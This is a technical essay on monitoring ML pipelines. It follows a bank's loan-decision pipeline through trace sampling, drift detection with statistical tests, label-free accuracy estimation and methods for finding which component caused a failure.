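According to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a service that handles 50,000 requests a minute produces more trace data than is useful to store, and most of the traces look alike. OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default, but busy services usually keep a sample.

In head sampling, the software decides at the root, before the request has run, whether to keep its trace, and all the later components follow that decision. This uses few resources, but Honeycomb, another monitoring company, notes that it can't select traces by their errors or total time. Tail sampling waits until the spans are complete, so it can keep every trace that contains an error, took too long or passed through a newly released service, as OpenTelemetry suggests. However, the system has to hold all the spans until the decision.

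OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues that a company doesn't need all of its traces if most of its requests succeed quickly and without errors. That is reasonable for finding crashes and delays, but a silent failure looks like a success. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a day and keeps every trace with an error or a long delay, plus 1% of the rest. If a fault silently spoils 50 applications a day, the bank would keep an average of one affected trace every two days. If a refused applicant asks why, there is a 99% chance that the bank has discarded the trace.

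The bank can solve the applicant's problem by keeping every refusal, because tail sampling happens after the outcome is known. It can't use the same method to pick out approved loans that will later default. At 10,000 decisions a day, the bank would do better to keep a small record of every decision.

### Matching a late label to its prediction

To evaluate an 8% estimate, the bank must match it with a repayment record that may arrive two years later. The repayment system probably identifies the loan by an account number, so the bank needs to store that number with the trace ID and the estimate. When the borrower repays or defaults, a program looks up the number and records the outcome next to the estimate.

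Sampling predictions and outcomes separately can destroy most of these matches. If the bank keeps a random 10% of its predictions and a separate random 10% of outcomes, it keeps both records for only 1% of loans. Shankar and Parameswaran suggest applying the same hash function to the identifiers on both sides. A hash function turns each identifier into a fixed number that looks random. If both systems keep only the records whose numbers fall in the lowest tenth of the range, they keep the same loans, and 10% of the pairs survive.

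Shankar and Parameswaran also want to save memory by replacing matched pairs with running totals, but this can make the sample unfair. When many labels arrive at once, they free up many places in the sample, and the next predictions get in more easily than earlier ones did.

The timing of the labels can bias an evaluation even without sampling. On a two-year loan, a default may be obvious after four months, but the bank can't confirm full repayment until the end. After six months, nearly all the known outcomes are defaults, so a model scored only on those would appear to greatly underestimate the risk of default. The bank can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age, for example by taking all the loans made in January and counting how many had defaulted by July.

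### OpenTelemetry's unfinished vocabulary for AI

OpenTelemetry's interfaces and protocol define how programs create and exchange records, and its semantic conventions provide common names for what the records describe (OpenTelemetry, 2026). A web request so recorded looks the same in a trace regardless of the programming language used.

The conventions for generative AI do the same for calls to language models. They name a span after the operation and the model, and define attributes for the provider, the model and the number of tokens. They also cover retrieving documents, planning and using tools. These names are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists the revisions, including one in version 1.37 that renamed the provider attribute, so a chart built on the old name would go blank after an upgrade.

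In June 2026, the project moved these conventions into their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository had no official release by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran found everything in it still marked "Development". Other parts of OpenTelemetry are more settled. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1 of its language for editing traces, metrics and logs, and promised compatibility for all later 1.x versions.

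Providers can use the same name for different quantities. They often store text they have recently processed and charge less for reusing it. The conventions count this cached text as input. So does OpenAI, but Anthropic leaves it out of its input count and reports it separately, as Holloran explains. If a request has 10,000 tokens and 9,000 come from the cache, a program that copies each provider's figure directly will record 10,000 input tokens for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic. The program has to add Anthropic's figures together before recording the total.

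The conventions also leave out prompts and answers unless a company chooses to record them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* explains that users may type in personal information, the text can be very long, and sending it may slow the application down. These are good reasons, but by default the trace of a fluent wrong answer shows only which model wrote it and how long it took, not what went wrong.

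Writing the code that creates the spans takes substantial engineering time for each new AI framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

### Bolt-on observability and mltrace

The effort of adding logging was already an obstacle when Shankar and Parameswaran wrote their paper. TFX, a framework for whole pipelines, logged each component, but its users had to rewrite their data processing, models and serving with the tools it supported. Products that monitored only a model's inputs and predictions were easier to install, but couldn't show where in the pipeline a fault began. Shankar and Parameswaran proposed a "bolt-on" system that wraps around a company's existing code.

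In mltrace, their prototype, an engineer adds a short annotation to the function that runs a component, pointing to the variables that hold its inputs and outputs. The tool stores three kinds of object:

- A Component holds a component's name, description, owner and tags, along with any checks to run before and after it.
- A ComponentRun describes one execution, with its start and end times, inputs, outputs, code version and the earlier runs it depended on.
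- An IOPointer identifies one input or output, such as a file called features.csv, and holds its data.

If one run wrote features.csv and a later run read it, mltrace links the two, so nobody has to declare which component feeds which. To explain an output, mltrace finds the run that produced it, then the runs that produced that run's inputs, and so on back to the start. For the bank, this search could lead from the refusal to the risk estimate, then to the model file, and then to the training data. A single search would recover both the lineage and the path of the request.

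The weak point is the reliance on names. If a job overwrites features.csv every night, the name alone doesn't identify which night's file a run used.

When the paper appeared, the mltrace prototype could log runs and answer basic queries, but its library of ready-made checks was incomplete. It had more than 400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which suggests interest more than use. It is unclear whether mltrace developed much further, but the bolt-on idea did, at least for ordinary software. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that captures traces from running Linux programs without changing their source code. The tool starts with request rates, errors, delays and the dependencies between services. A bank would probably still have to annotate its own code to record which rule led to an applicant's refusal.

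### Time and cost for each pipeline

Salesforce measured the speed, throughput and error rate of every model but still missed problems in its AI agents. In the company's April 2026 study, Prasad reports that a model could stay within its own time limit and still, combined with other models, exceed the agent's limit, which was 5 to 8 seconds for chat.

Prasad doesn't say how often this happened, but delays can accumulate across components, as errors do. If an agent uses three models that each meet their time limit on 95% of calls, and it is late whenever any of them is, it will be on time for about 86% of requests, assuming the delays are independent. Salesforce began recording each agent's total response time with a breakdown by component, so that a team could see which model was delaying a particular workflow.

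Costs had the same problem. When five types of agent shared a model, the records showed the model's total cost but not which types of agent were expensive to run. After Salesforce added the originating pipeline's ID to the usage records, it could report the cost of each type. This is one company's account of its own system, but any company whose pipelines share models would have the same gap in its records.

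### Replaying a request

Replay means running a stored request through the pipeline again to reproduce a fault or test a repair. Some replays need very little data. For example, Prasad re-ran 30 days of traffic logs with more irregular gaps between requests to see whether the servers would keep up. Reproducing a particular answer needs much more, because the inputs, versions and arithmetic all have to match the original run.

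Inputs from outside are the first to change. If the refused applicant pays off a credit card, the bureau may return a score of 655 next week instead of 640. The bank can replay the stored 640 instead of requesting the score again. Some of Shome and colleagues' interviewees save intermediate outputs anyway, to inspect them or to resume after a crash. But the bank can use a stored score only to test its own components, not to check whether the bureau made a mistake.

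Versions can also change between a request and its replay. If the bank's code loads "the current risk model", a replay in March uses the model that is current in March, even if an older one handled the original request. Pinning avoids this by naming an exact version, and the rules and software libraries must be pinned too. If another company hosts a language model, the name in the request may not identify the model that responds, so Wang advises recording both the model requested and the model served. The record will show if a replay used a different model, but the original can't be rerun once the provider has retired it.

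Even with identical inputs and versions, a language model may give different answers, because it normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities. Engineers can make it always choose the most probable token, but the computed probabilities can still vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

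An engineer can respond by replaying the request many times. A fault that appears in 3% of runs has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 100 replays. The bank's risk model and rules use no randomness, so one replay with the stored inputs and versions should normally be enough.

### Storage and privacy

Shankar and Parameswaran wrote the bolt-on proposal, and one of them had worked at a startup that had to purge its logs every few months. Besides sampling, they suggest storing histograms, which count how many values fall in each range. A histogram of incomes can show that this month's applicants are poorer than last month's, but it can't show why any particular applicant was refused.

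Raw text is fairly cheap to store. Salesforce's system processed 136 billion tokens in March 2026. At roughly four bytes per token of English, that is about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Keeping the text searchable in a monitoring service would cost far more.

Privacy is the stronger objection to recording requests. An interviewee who handles sensitive client data told Shome and colleagues that it is "fundamental that we don't store any information". Teams in that position rely instead on weaker signals, such as user complaints.

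Where storage is allowed, a company can redact personal details or delete records quickly, but both remove information it may need later. If the bank removes names and addresses, it can no longer replay the fraud check, which depends on them. If it deletes every trace after 30 days and a borrower defaults in the second year, it will have no trace to match with the default. A sensible compromise is to delete the application form early and keep the estimate, the versions and the rule that fired for as long as the loan runs, unless the law requires something else. Wang recommends settling such questions, including who may read the content and where it may be sent, before recording any of it.

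### Sequence and cause

OpenTelemetry's *Overview* calls the links in its example trace "causal relationships", in the sense that the parent operation started the child. A slow or unusual span did not necessarily cause the problem under investigation. If the fraud vendor and the credit bureau both respond slowly at noon, the trace shows two slow calls, but the cause may be the bank's own overloaded network, which has no span.

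The refusal in the loan trace raises the same difficulty. The trace shows that the credit score of 640 fed into the 11% estimate, but not whether a different score would have changed the decision. Suppose an engineer re-runs the risk model with a score of 700 and everything else unchanged, and the estimate falls only to 10.4%, so the bank would still have refused. When the engineer restores the original score and changes the annual income to 48,000, the estimate falls to 9% and the refusal rule no longer fires. The trace contains neither of these estimates because the pipeline never ran those cases.

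## Detecting change at each point of the pipeline

A trace records what happened to one application, but many faults become visible only when the bank compares thousands of them. A credit score of 640 looks normal on its own, even on a day when a fault has lowered every score by 30 points. The bank can compare the incoming forms, each intermediate output and the final decisions. The simplest checks need almost no statistics.

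### Checking the data itself

Data validation means testing incoming data against written expectations before a model uses it. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google warned in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that input errors can cancel out any gain from better training. Google's engineers write their expectations into a schema, which specifies each column's type, the minimum share of rows in which it must appear and, where possible, its permitted values. The bank's schema might require monthly income to be a number, present on at least 99% of forms and never negative.

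A value can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. Amazon's *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* mentions accidental changes of scale. If the bank's app starts sending incomes in cents, 3,000 becomes 300,000, which is still a positive number. A badly chosen default value can also change a model's predictions. In the loan trace, the cleaning code turned a blank into four years at the current address. The bank therefore has to check for missing values before the cleaning step fills them in.

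Old data also passes a schema check. A table of credit scores that stopped updating last Tuesday still has the right columns and plausible numbers, so the bank also needs a freshness check that compares the newest timestamp with the current time. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a short delay in one input may hurt a model badly, while a fault that empties a whole group of columns may have little effect.

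Text columns are harder to validate. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that Google's and Amazon's methods raised many false alarms on them. Checking against a list of permitted values, for example, flags every new account number as an error. Song's method instead uses large collections of existing data to infer a pattern, such as two letters followed by eight digits. Part of the method now ships in a Microsoft product.

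### Training-serving skew

A model's live data can also differ from its training data because two teams wrote separate versions of the same calculation. Engineers call this training-serving skew. Almeida, writing for the digital bank Nubank, gives the example of a credit model with an input for transfers in the last 24 hours. The engineer who wrote the live version counted transfers since midnight, so the live values were often too low. In another of Almeida's examples, the training data marks a missing value as missing, but the live system sends a zero.

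A team at Google found that a text column was lower case in the live data but mixed case in the training data. A model treats "Farmer" and "farmer" as different values. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model measurably improved.

Nubank finds skew by calculating each case's inputs both ways, joining the two records by case ID and comparing them. The share of exact matches is a useful start but can mislead. In Almeida's illustration, one input matches for about 90% of cases on 2 January and 60% on 5 January, yet the average error is larger on 2 January because a few values are wildly wrong. The join must also keep cases that appear on only one side, since these may be applications the live model was never meant to score, such as second loans when it was trained only on first loans. A bank can run all these comparisons before launching a new model by having it score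 live applications without using its predictions.

Almeida finds that most mismatches after launch come from upstream services that change without notice, and that they typically appear as a sudden, lasting drop in the match rate. Google Cloud's *The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function* describes a simpler check, now built into a database, that compares summary statistics of the live data with those from training. It needs no matching records, but it would miss a bug that gave each applicant somebody else's credit score, because the scores as a group would be unchanged.

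### Validation at Instagram's scale

An engineer can set thresholds by hand for 20 columns, but this becomes unmanageable for 20,000. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) worked with two recommendation pipelines of that size, which a longer version, *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), identifies as Instagram's. Instagram's owner, Meta, had first alerted engineers whenever the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. The alerts were so often false that engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method.

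Missing a real fault was harmful too, because the pipelines regularly retrained their models on the latest data. If a new version of an app breaks the sound, the audio columns become inaccurate, and a model retrained on them learns incorrect patterns. Its predictions then get worse again once the sound is fixed. Testing the retrained model on held-out cases doesn't reveal the problem, because those cases come from the same faulty days.

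Shankar and colleagues' method, GATE, reduces each day's data to six statistics per column, including the share of values present, the mean and the number of distinct values. It calculates how many standard deviations each statistic is from the past week's average, then averages these distances over groups of columns that tend to change together. It then compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alarm if even those are very different, so an ordinary Saturday doesn't trigger an alarm if it resembles earlier Saturdays.

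Shankar and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the days that led to a drop in model performance, then measured what share of its alarms were correct. GATE's share was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one pipeline and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1. These ratios are based on few events, since each data set covered about a month and contained 5 to 18 bad days, depending on how large a drop counted as bad. On the pipeline that failed more often, the earlier method did slightly better on average across all thresholds.

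### Two tests for drift

Once the data passes its basic checks, the bank can test whether its distribution has moved. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one numerical column at a time. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of cases with a value of at most *x*, calculated once for a reference period and once for recent data. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{ref}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

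If 30% of last year's applicants scored 650 or less and 38% of this week's did, *D* is at least 0.08. With *n* cases in each sample, the test raises an alarm at the 1% level when *D* exceeds about 1.63√(2/*n*). This threshold is 7.3 percentage points for samples of 1,000, 2.3 points for 10,000 and 0.23 points for a million. A very large company will therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter.

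The test can also miss a small group of badly corrupted cases. If a bug sets 1% of incomes to zero, *D* rises by at most one percentage point, which is well below the limit for 10,000 applications. Because the test checks each column separately, it also can't detect a change in how columns relate to each other.

Shankar and colleagues got many false alarms from this test and blamed outliers, arguing that 1% of extreme values can make the statistic large. But *D* never exceeds the share of cases that changed, so 1% of values can't make it large. Their formula appears to take the largest difference between the matching percentiles of two periods, from the 1st to the 99th, so a single extreme percentile can make the result large. They had more success with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which adds up the gaps over the whole range. Even the textbook test would probably have raised too many alarms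 with millions of rows.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole cases. It needs a kernel, a function *k* that measures how similar two cases are, typically from 1 for identical cases down towards 0 for very different ones. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the usual estimate for *n* reference cases *x* and *m* recent cases *y*:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

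The squared MMD is the sum of the average similarities within each sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. For example, suppose one reference applicant has a high income and a high card balance, and the other has a low income and a low balance. Of the two recent applicants, one has a high income and a low balance, and the other has a low income and a high balance. Each column still has one high and one low value, so *D* is zero for both columns. If the similarity is 1 for identical applicants, 0.37 for applicants who differ in one column and 0.14 for those who differ in both, the average is 0.57 within each sample and 0.37 between the samples. The squared MMD is then 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40.

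A permutation test checks whether such a value is unusual by pooling the cases, relabeling them "reference" and "recent" at random many times, and counting how often the value under random labels is larger than the real one. This is slow, because two samples of 10,000 cases contain about 200 million pairs. The result is also a single number that doesn't show which column changed. For images and other data with many dimensions, Klaise and colleagues recommend compressing each case to fewer numbers before testing, but the test can't detect a change that the compression removes.

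### The number of false alarms

If a pipeline has six components with 20 measurements each, and every measurement is tested daily at the 1% level, engineers will run 120 tests a day. Even if nothing changes, they can expect an average of 1.2 false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, they will get at least one false alarm on 70% of days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.01/120, or about 0.00008. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 1%, but it makes each test less sensitive. If a measurement shifts by three times its usual random error, the chance of detecting the shift that day falls from 66% for a test at the 1% level to 18% for the corrected test. If the shift persists and each day's data is independent, the average wait for an alarm grows from a day and a half to nearly six days. A permutation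 test also needs around 12,000 shuffles to resolve such a small probability.

Klaise and colleagues mention a less strict alternative that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the 120 results from most to least surprising and loosens the limit with each rank. The first result has to meet the Bonferroni level, but the thirtieth only has to meet a level 30 times higher, and if it does, the first 30 all count as alarms. This suits a pipeline, where one fault often changes many measurements at once. For example, a wrong income also changes the estimated risk and the refusal rate.

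### Where to put the detectors

Drift in the raw inputs often has little effect on the final decision. If more applicants type their phone numbers with a country code, a detector on the application form will raise an alarm, but the cleaning code may remove the country code anyway, or the risk model may give almost no weight to that column.

An alarm on an intermediate output is more likely to matter, but its cause is more ambiguous. If credit scores fall, the bank may have attracted poorer applicants or the bureau may have released a new version of its model. The trace doesn't show which happened, because the bureau doesn't report its model version.

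A detector on the final decisions covers what applicants experience, but it can miss changes that cancel each other out. For example, the refusal rate may stay at 20% while the bank refuses more farmers and fewer teachers. The bank therefore needs detectors at every handover between stages. *Desiderata for next generation of ML model serving* (Akoush, Paleyes and colleagues, 2022) likewise recommends giving engineers access to every intermediate output while the pipeline runs. A reasonable rule would be to log drift in raw inputs and call an engineer only if the drift also appears later in the pipeline or the data fails a basic check.

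### Testing downstream change given upstream context

In this example, a campaign aimed at students and a new bureau model have the same effect on the average credit score. The bank can resolve some of this ambiguity by comparing the scores of similar applicants over time.

| | Share of students | Students' average | Others' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 10% | 600 | 700 | 690 |
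| After a student campaign | 40% | 600 | 700 | 660 |
| After a new bureau model | 10% | 570 | 670 | 660 |

An ordinary drift test on the scores would raise an alarm in both cases. Context-aware drift detection, which Cobb and Van Looveren introduced, raises one only for changes that a shift in a chosen context can't explain. Here the context is whether an applicant is a student, and only the new bureau model changes the scores within each group.

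With two groups, the bank could simply run two tests. Cobb and Van Looveren's method also handles contexts made of many numbers:

1. A classifier estimates how likely a case with a given context is to be recent. For students in the example, this probability is high after the campaign.
2. A modified MMD compares the scores of reference and recent cases, giving weight mainly to pairs with similar contexts.
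3. The program relabels the cases at random, as in a permutation test, but uses the classifier's probabilities. Each shuffled data set therefore keeps the surplus of students among the recent cases.
4. If the real MMD exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, something other than the context has changed.

In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary tests raise far too many false alarms, while the new method's false alarm rate stayed at its stated level. Cobb and Van Looveren also tested the method on a model that sorts photographs into six broad classes, using the model's predictions as the context. The method detected changes to the pictures within one or two classes more reliably than the ordinary MMD test, and the two did equally well when three or more classes changed.

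Akoush and colleagues suggest using upstream data in a pipeline as the context for drift observed downstream. The idea is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it, because their position paper includes no experiments and Cobb and Van Looveren didn't test chains of components. The reference data must contain cases with similar contexts, so the method can't judge scores for a kind of applicant the bank has never had before. The method may also treat errors as expected if the context itself is wrong. For example, if the cleaning code stops converting monthly incomes to annual ones, every applicant will appear to be poor and the model's risk estimates will rise. Those estimates are consistent with the incorrect incomes, so the method won't flag them, and the bank still needs a separate check on the incomes.

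### Estimating accuracy without labels

Drift tests measure change, but the bank wants to know whether its decisions have become worse. Confidence-based performance estimation tries to estimate this from the model's own probabilities. The probabilities must be calibrated, which means that of all the applicants with an estimated risk of 20%, about 20% would default.

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the calculation used in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. Let *p* be the estimated probability for each case and *t* the cut-off. The expected numbers of true and false positives and negatives are

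$$\widehat{TP}=\sum_{p\ge t}p,\quad \widehat{FP}=\sum_{p\ge t}(1-p),\quad \widehat{FN}=\sum_{p<t}p,\quad \widehat{TN}=\sum_{p<t}(1-p)$$

Suppose the estimated risk is 20% for 200 of 1,000 applicants and 3% for the other 800. The bank refuses anyone above 10%.

| | Expected to default | Expected to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 160 |
| Approved | 24 | 776 |

On the day of the decision, the bank can already expect its model to catch 40 of the 64 future defaulters. The method also covers refused applicants, but the bank will never learn their outcomes, so it can't check whether the 20% is right.

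*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on classifiers that screen text for safety, proves that the average score equals the share of correct verdicts if the scores are calibrated to current traffic. It adds that drift erodes this calibration. In a recession, the default rates in the example might double to 40% and 6% even though the households' forms look the same as before. There would then be 128 defaulters, but the estimate would stay at 64.

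A change in the mix of applicants can also break the condition. Suppose a model estimates 5% for everyone, but the true rate is 4% for homeowners and 6% for renters. The estimate is right on average when half the applicants rent, but if the share of renters rises to 80%, the true average rate becomes 5.6%. The model's estimates stay right on average after such a shift only if it is calibrated within each group whose share changes.

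Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates a model's accuracy without assuming that its probabilities are accurate. It uses old cases with known labels to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of predictions above the threshold equals the model's accuracy. If the model was right on 90% of those cases and 90% of its predictions had a confidence above 0.72, the threshold is 0.72. If 84% of today's predictions exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The threshold corrects for consistent overconfidence. But if the model becomes more confident on unfamiliar cases, the estimated accuracy rises as the real accuracy falls. Klaise and colleagues warn that models are often overconfident on such cases.

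### When one component's confidence feeds another

In a chain, a component usually receives its predecessor's best guess without the doubt attached to it. Suppose the bank adds a model that reads monthly incomes from photographs of payslips. For one applicant it gives 3,000 a probability of 80% and 800 a probability of 20%, and it passes on 3,000. The risk model estimates a 3% risk of default at that income and would have estimated 28% at 800. To allow for the doubt, the bank has to average over the possible readings:

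$$P(\text{default}\mid\text{photo})=\sum_{\text{income}}P(\text{default}\mid\text{income})\,P(\text{income}\mid\text{photo})$$

This gives 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 28% = 8%, if the photograph reveals nothing else about the risk. The risk model alone gives 3%, so an accuracy estimate based on it would be too high, even if both models are perfectly calibrated for the inputs they receive. Average thresholded confidence has the same weakness, because a misread income of 3,000 is an ordinary input for the risk model.

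If the bank trained its risk model on incomes that the same reader extracted, the model's estimates already account for the usual reading errors. But the estimates stop being calibrated when applicants start sending blurrier photographs.

One response is to calibrate every part separately. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) combines several monitors, each of which estimates the probability that some assumption about a system still holds. The raw monitors were often miscalibrated, so the paper corrects each one using cases where the truth is known before combining them. Teams can then develop their monitors independently, which would suit a bank that buys scores from two vendors. But the corrections come from old data, so drift can make any of them inaccurate. Calibrating each part alone also doesn't show how often two parts are wrong about the same case.

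### How far the open question has been answered

In 2020 Klaise and colleagues identified the link between label-free measures and real performance as one of the main open research topics. Six years later, Leest and colleagues still describe the correlation between drift measures and actual performance losses as weak. They show that one reason is that the same drift can have different causes with opposite consequences.

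Leest and colleagues use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. They consider two scenarios in which recorded activity falls. In the first, users listen less and are more likely to leave. In the second, their habits haven't changed, but the software fails to match half the users with their listening records and fills in zeros. They estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who do leave with the share of actual leavers the model identifies. They compared two established estimation methods with the assumption that performance hadn't changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

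| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble current ones. This is right when behaviour changes, but after the matching failure it treats active users with false zeros as inactive. Optimal transport pairs each current case with an old one and uses the old case's outcome, which is right for the matching failure but badly wrong when people really listen less. When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

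Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the observed changes on old, labelled data. If the pipeline's records show that matching failed for half the users, an engineer blanks the activity of half the old users, reweights the rest to match the current population, and measures the model's score on the result. Repeating this without the blanking estimates how much a repair would improve the score. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, separating pipeline faults from population changes generally improved both estimates. The method depends on the pipeline recording its own faults, so an unrecorded fault would still look like a change in the population.

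Other recent work relaxes one assumption at a time:

- Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate confidence separately for each class, because overconfidence is often worse when some classes are rare.
- *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) replaces the mix of classes the detector predicts with the mix in its training data. Most of the resulting errors in the estimated error rate stayed below 0.1 as the predictions drifted, and average confidence was more sensitive to that drift. The substitution should help less when the true mix changes, as it would for a bank in a recession.
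- *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) brings in a second, broadly trained model, on the grounds that a model's own outputs become unreliable evidence under drift.
- *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate evaluator to predict accuracy from measures of drift, but it first has to adapt to a new setting with some labelled data.

An engineer who knows what kind of change occurred can often estimate its effect on a single model well. These studies all evaluate one model at a time, so they don't show how errors in the estimates combine along a chain of models. No method can detect a change in outcomes if every input and output stays the same.

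Only labels can reveal such a change, though a modest number may be enough. If a model is right about 90% of the time, you can estimate its accuracy to within about three percentage points by checking 400 randomly chosen cases. A company that classifies photographs can pay people to check 400 of them within a week, but a bank has to wait to learn the outcome of a two-year loan and until then must rely on early signs such as missed first payments.

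## Finding which component is at fault

After the bank learns that its decisions have become worse, it still has to find out which component to repair. Leest and colleagues point out that lineage records can lead an engineer to the table or transformation that introduced a problem, but don't show how much the problem affected the model.

An engineer can measure a component's effect in three ways, which need different information and answer different questions.

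| Method | What it needs | What its answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one component's output and re-run the rest | Correct intermediate outputs, usually from people | How much the final result would improve if this component made no mistakes |
| Disturb the input and see which outputs change | Rules for how far each output may change, but no correct answers | How often this component is unstable |
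| Compare two periods and swap in one change at a time | Labelled data from both periods, and usually a diagram of what causes what | How much of the drop in performance this change accounts for |

### Correcting one component and re-running the rest

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried the most direct method on a system that writes captions for photographs. It had three components, which its engineers had trained separately:

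- The visual detector lists words for what the photograph shows, each with a confidence score. It knows only the 1,000 most common words in the training captions.
- The language model turns those words into the 500 most likely sentences, without access to the photograph.
- The reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks the best match.

One of the system's captions mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. Improving any one of these three components could have prevented the mistake.

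In another case, the photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly listed a computer as well. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model gave such a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses that it produced a sentence about a person instead.

Since looking at the errors didn't settle which component to improve, Nushi and colleagues measured the effect of improving each one. They hired people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site and proceeded in four steps:

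1. Workers rated the captions of 1,000 photographs from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5.
2. Other workers corrected one component's output. They added and removed words in the detector's lists, deleted clumsy or nonsensical sentences from the language model's output, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions.
3. The researchers put the corrected output back into the pipeline and ran the remaining components.
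4. Workers rated the new captions.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The experiment showed that improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, contrary to what the system's designers had assumed. The reranker did not necessarily make the most mistakes, though. It comes last, so a perfect choice can make up for earlier errors whenever one of the ten captions is good. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the ten, so no reranker could have helped.

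The language model's small gain can also mislead, because workers could delete its bad sentences but couldn't write better ones, and most of the sentences they deleted had other faults too. Its weakness became clear when workers corrected the detector. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both objects and activities. Correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%, because the language model often couldn't use an accurate verb sensibly and wrote phrases such as "A woman holding an office". That drop is only seven photographs and could be chance, but the correct verbs clearly didn't help. Nushi and colleagues conclude that a better detector would also need a better language model.

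The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, and correcting everything together gained 29.1, so on average combining the corrections added only a little. Nushi and colleagues published no results for pairs of components, which would have shown which corrections depended on each other most.

The most expensive test, which corrected all three components, cost at most $1,850, probably far less than building a better version of even one of them. But the experiment measured the gain from components that perform as well as a person, and engineers may not be able to build those. If they could achieve only a third of the reranker's possible gain but two thirds of the detector's, they would gain about 5 points from the reranker and 7 from the detector, so the detector would be the better choice. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing such partial improvements by applying only some of the workers'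 corrections.

The method requires intermediate outputs that people can read and correct. A loan officer can correct the cleaned income by comparing it with a payslip, but can't work out the right fraud score from an application. The right answer for the risk model is the repayment record, which arrives up to two years later.

### Disturbing the input and comparing traces

Engineers who don't know the correct output may still know how the output should respond to a change in the input. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph of a speed sign should not change the predicted speed limit. A metamorphic relation is an expectation about how the outputs for an original input and an altered one should relate. For the bank, one relation might be that adding a country code to an applicant's phone number must not change the fraud score by more than 2 points.

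Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use such relations to divide the blame among the components of a pipeline. Their program runs the pipeline on an input *x* and on a disturbed version *g*(*x*), records a trace of each run, and compares the two component by component. The score *Sᵢ* is 1 if component *i* satisfied all its relations and 0 if it broke any. The score *S* for the whole system is the product of these, so it is 0 if even one component broke a relation. Each component's failure contribution is then

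$$FC_i=\frac{\sum (1-S_i)\,[S=0]}{\sum [S=0]},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

Both sums run over all pairs of inputs and disturbances, and [*S* = 0] is 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise. *FCᵢ* is therefore the share of failing runs in which component *i* broke a relation, and *αᵢ* rescales these shares to add up to 1. Suppose the bank disturbs 100 applications. The fraud score breaks a relation in 30 of them and the risk model in 20. Both do in 10 of these, so 40 runs fail in total. The failure contributions are then 0.75 and 0.5, and the rescaled shares are 0.6 and 0.4.

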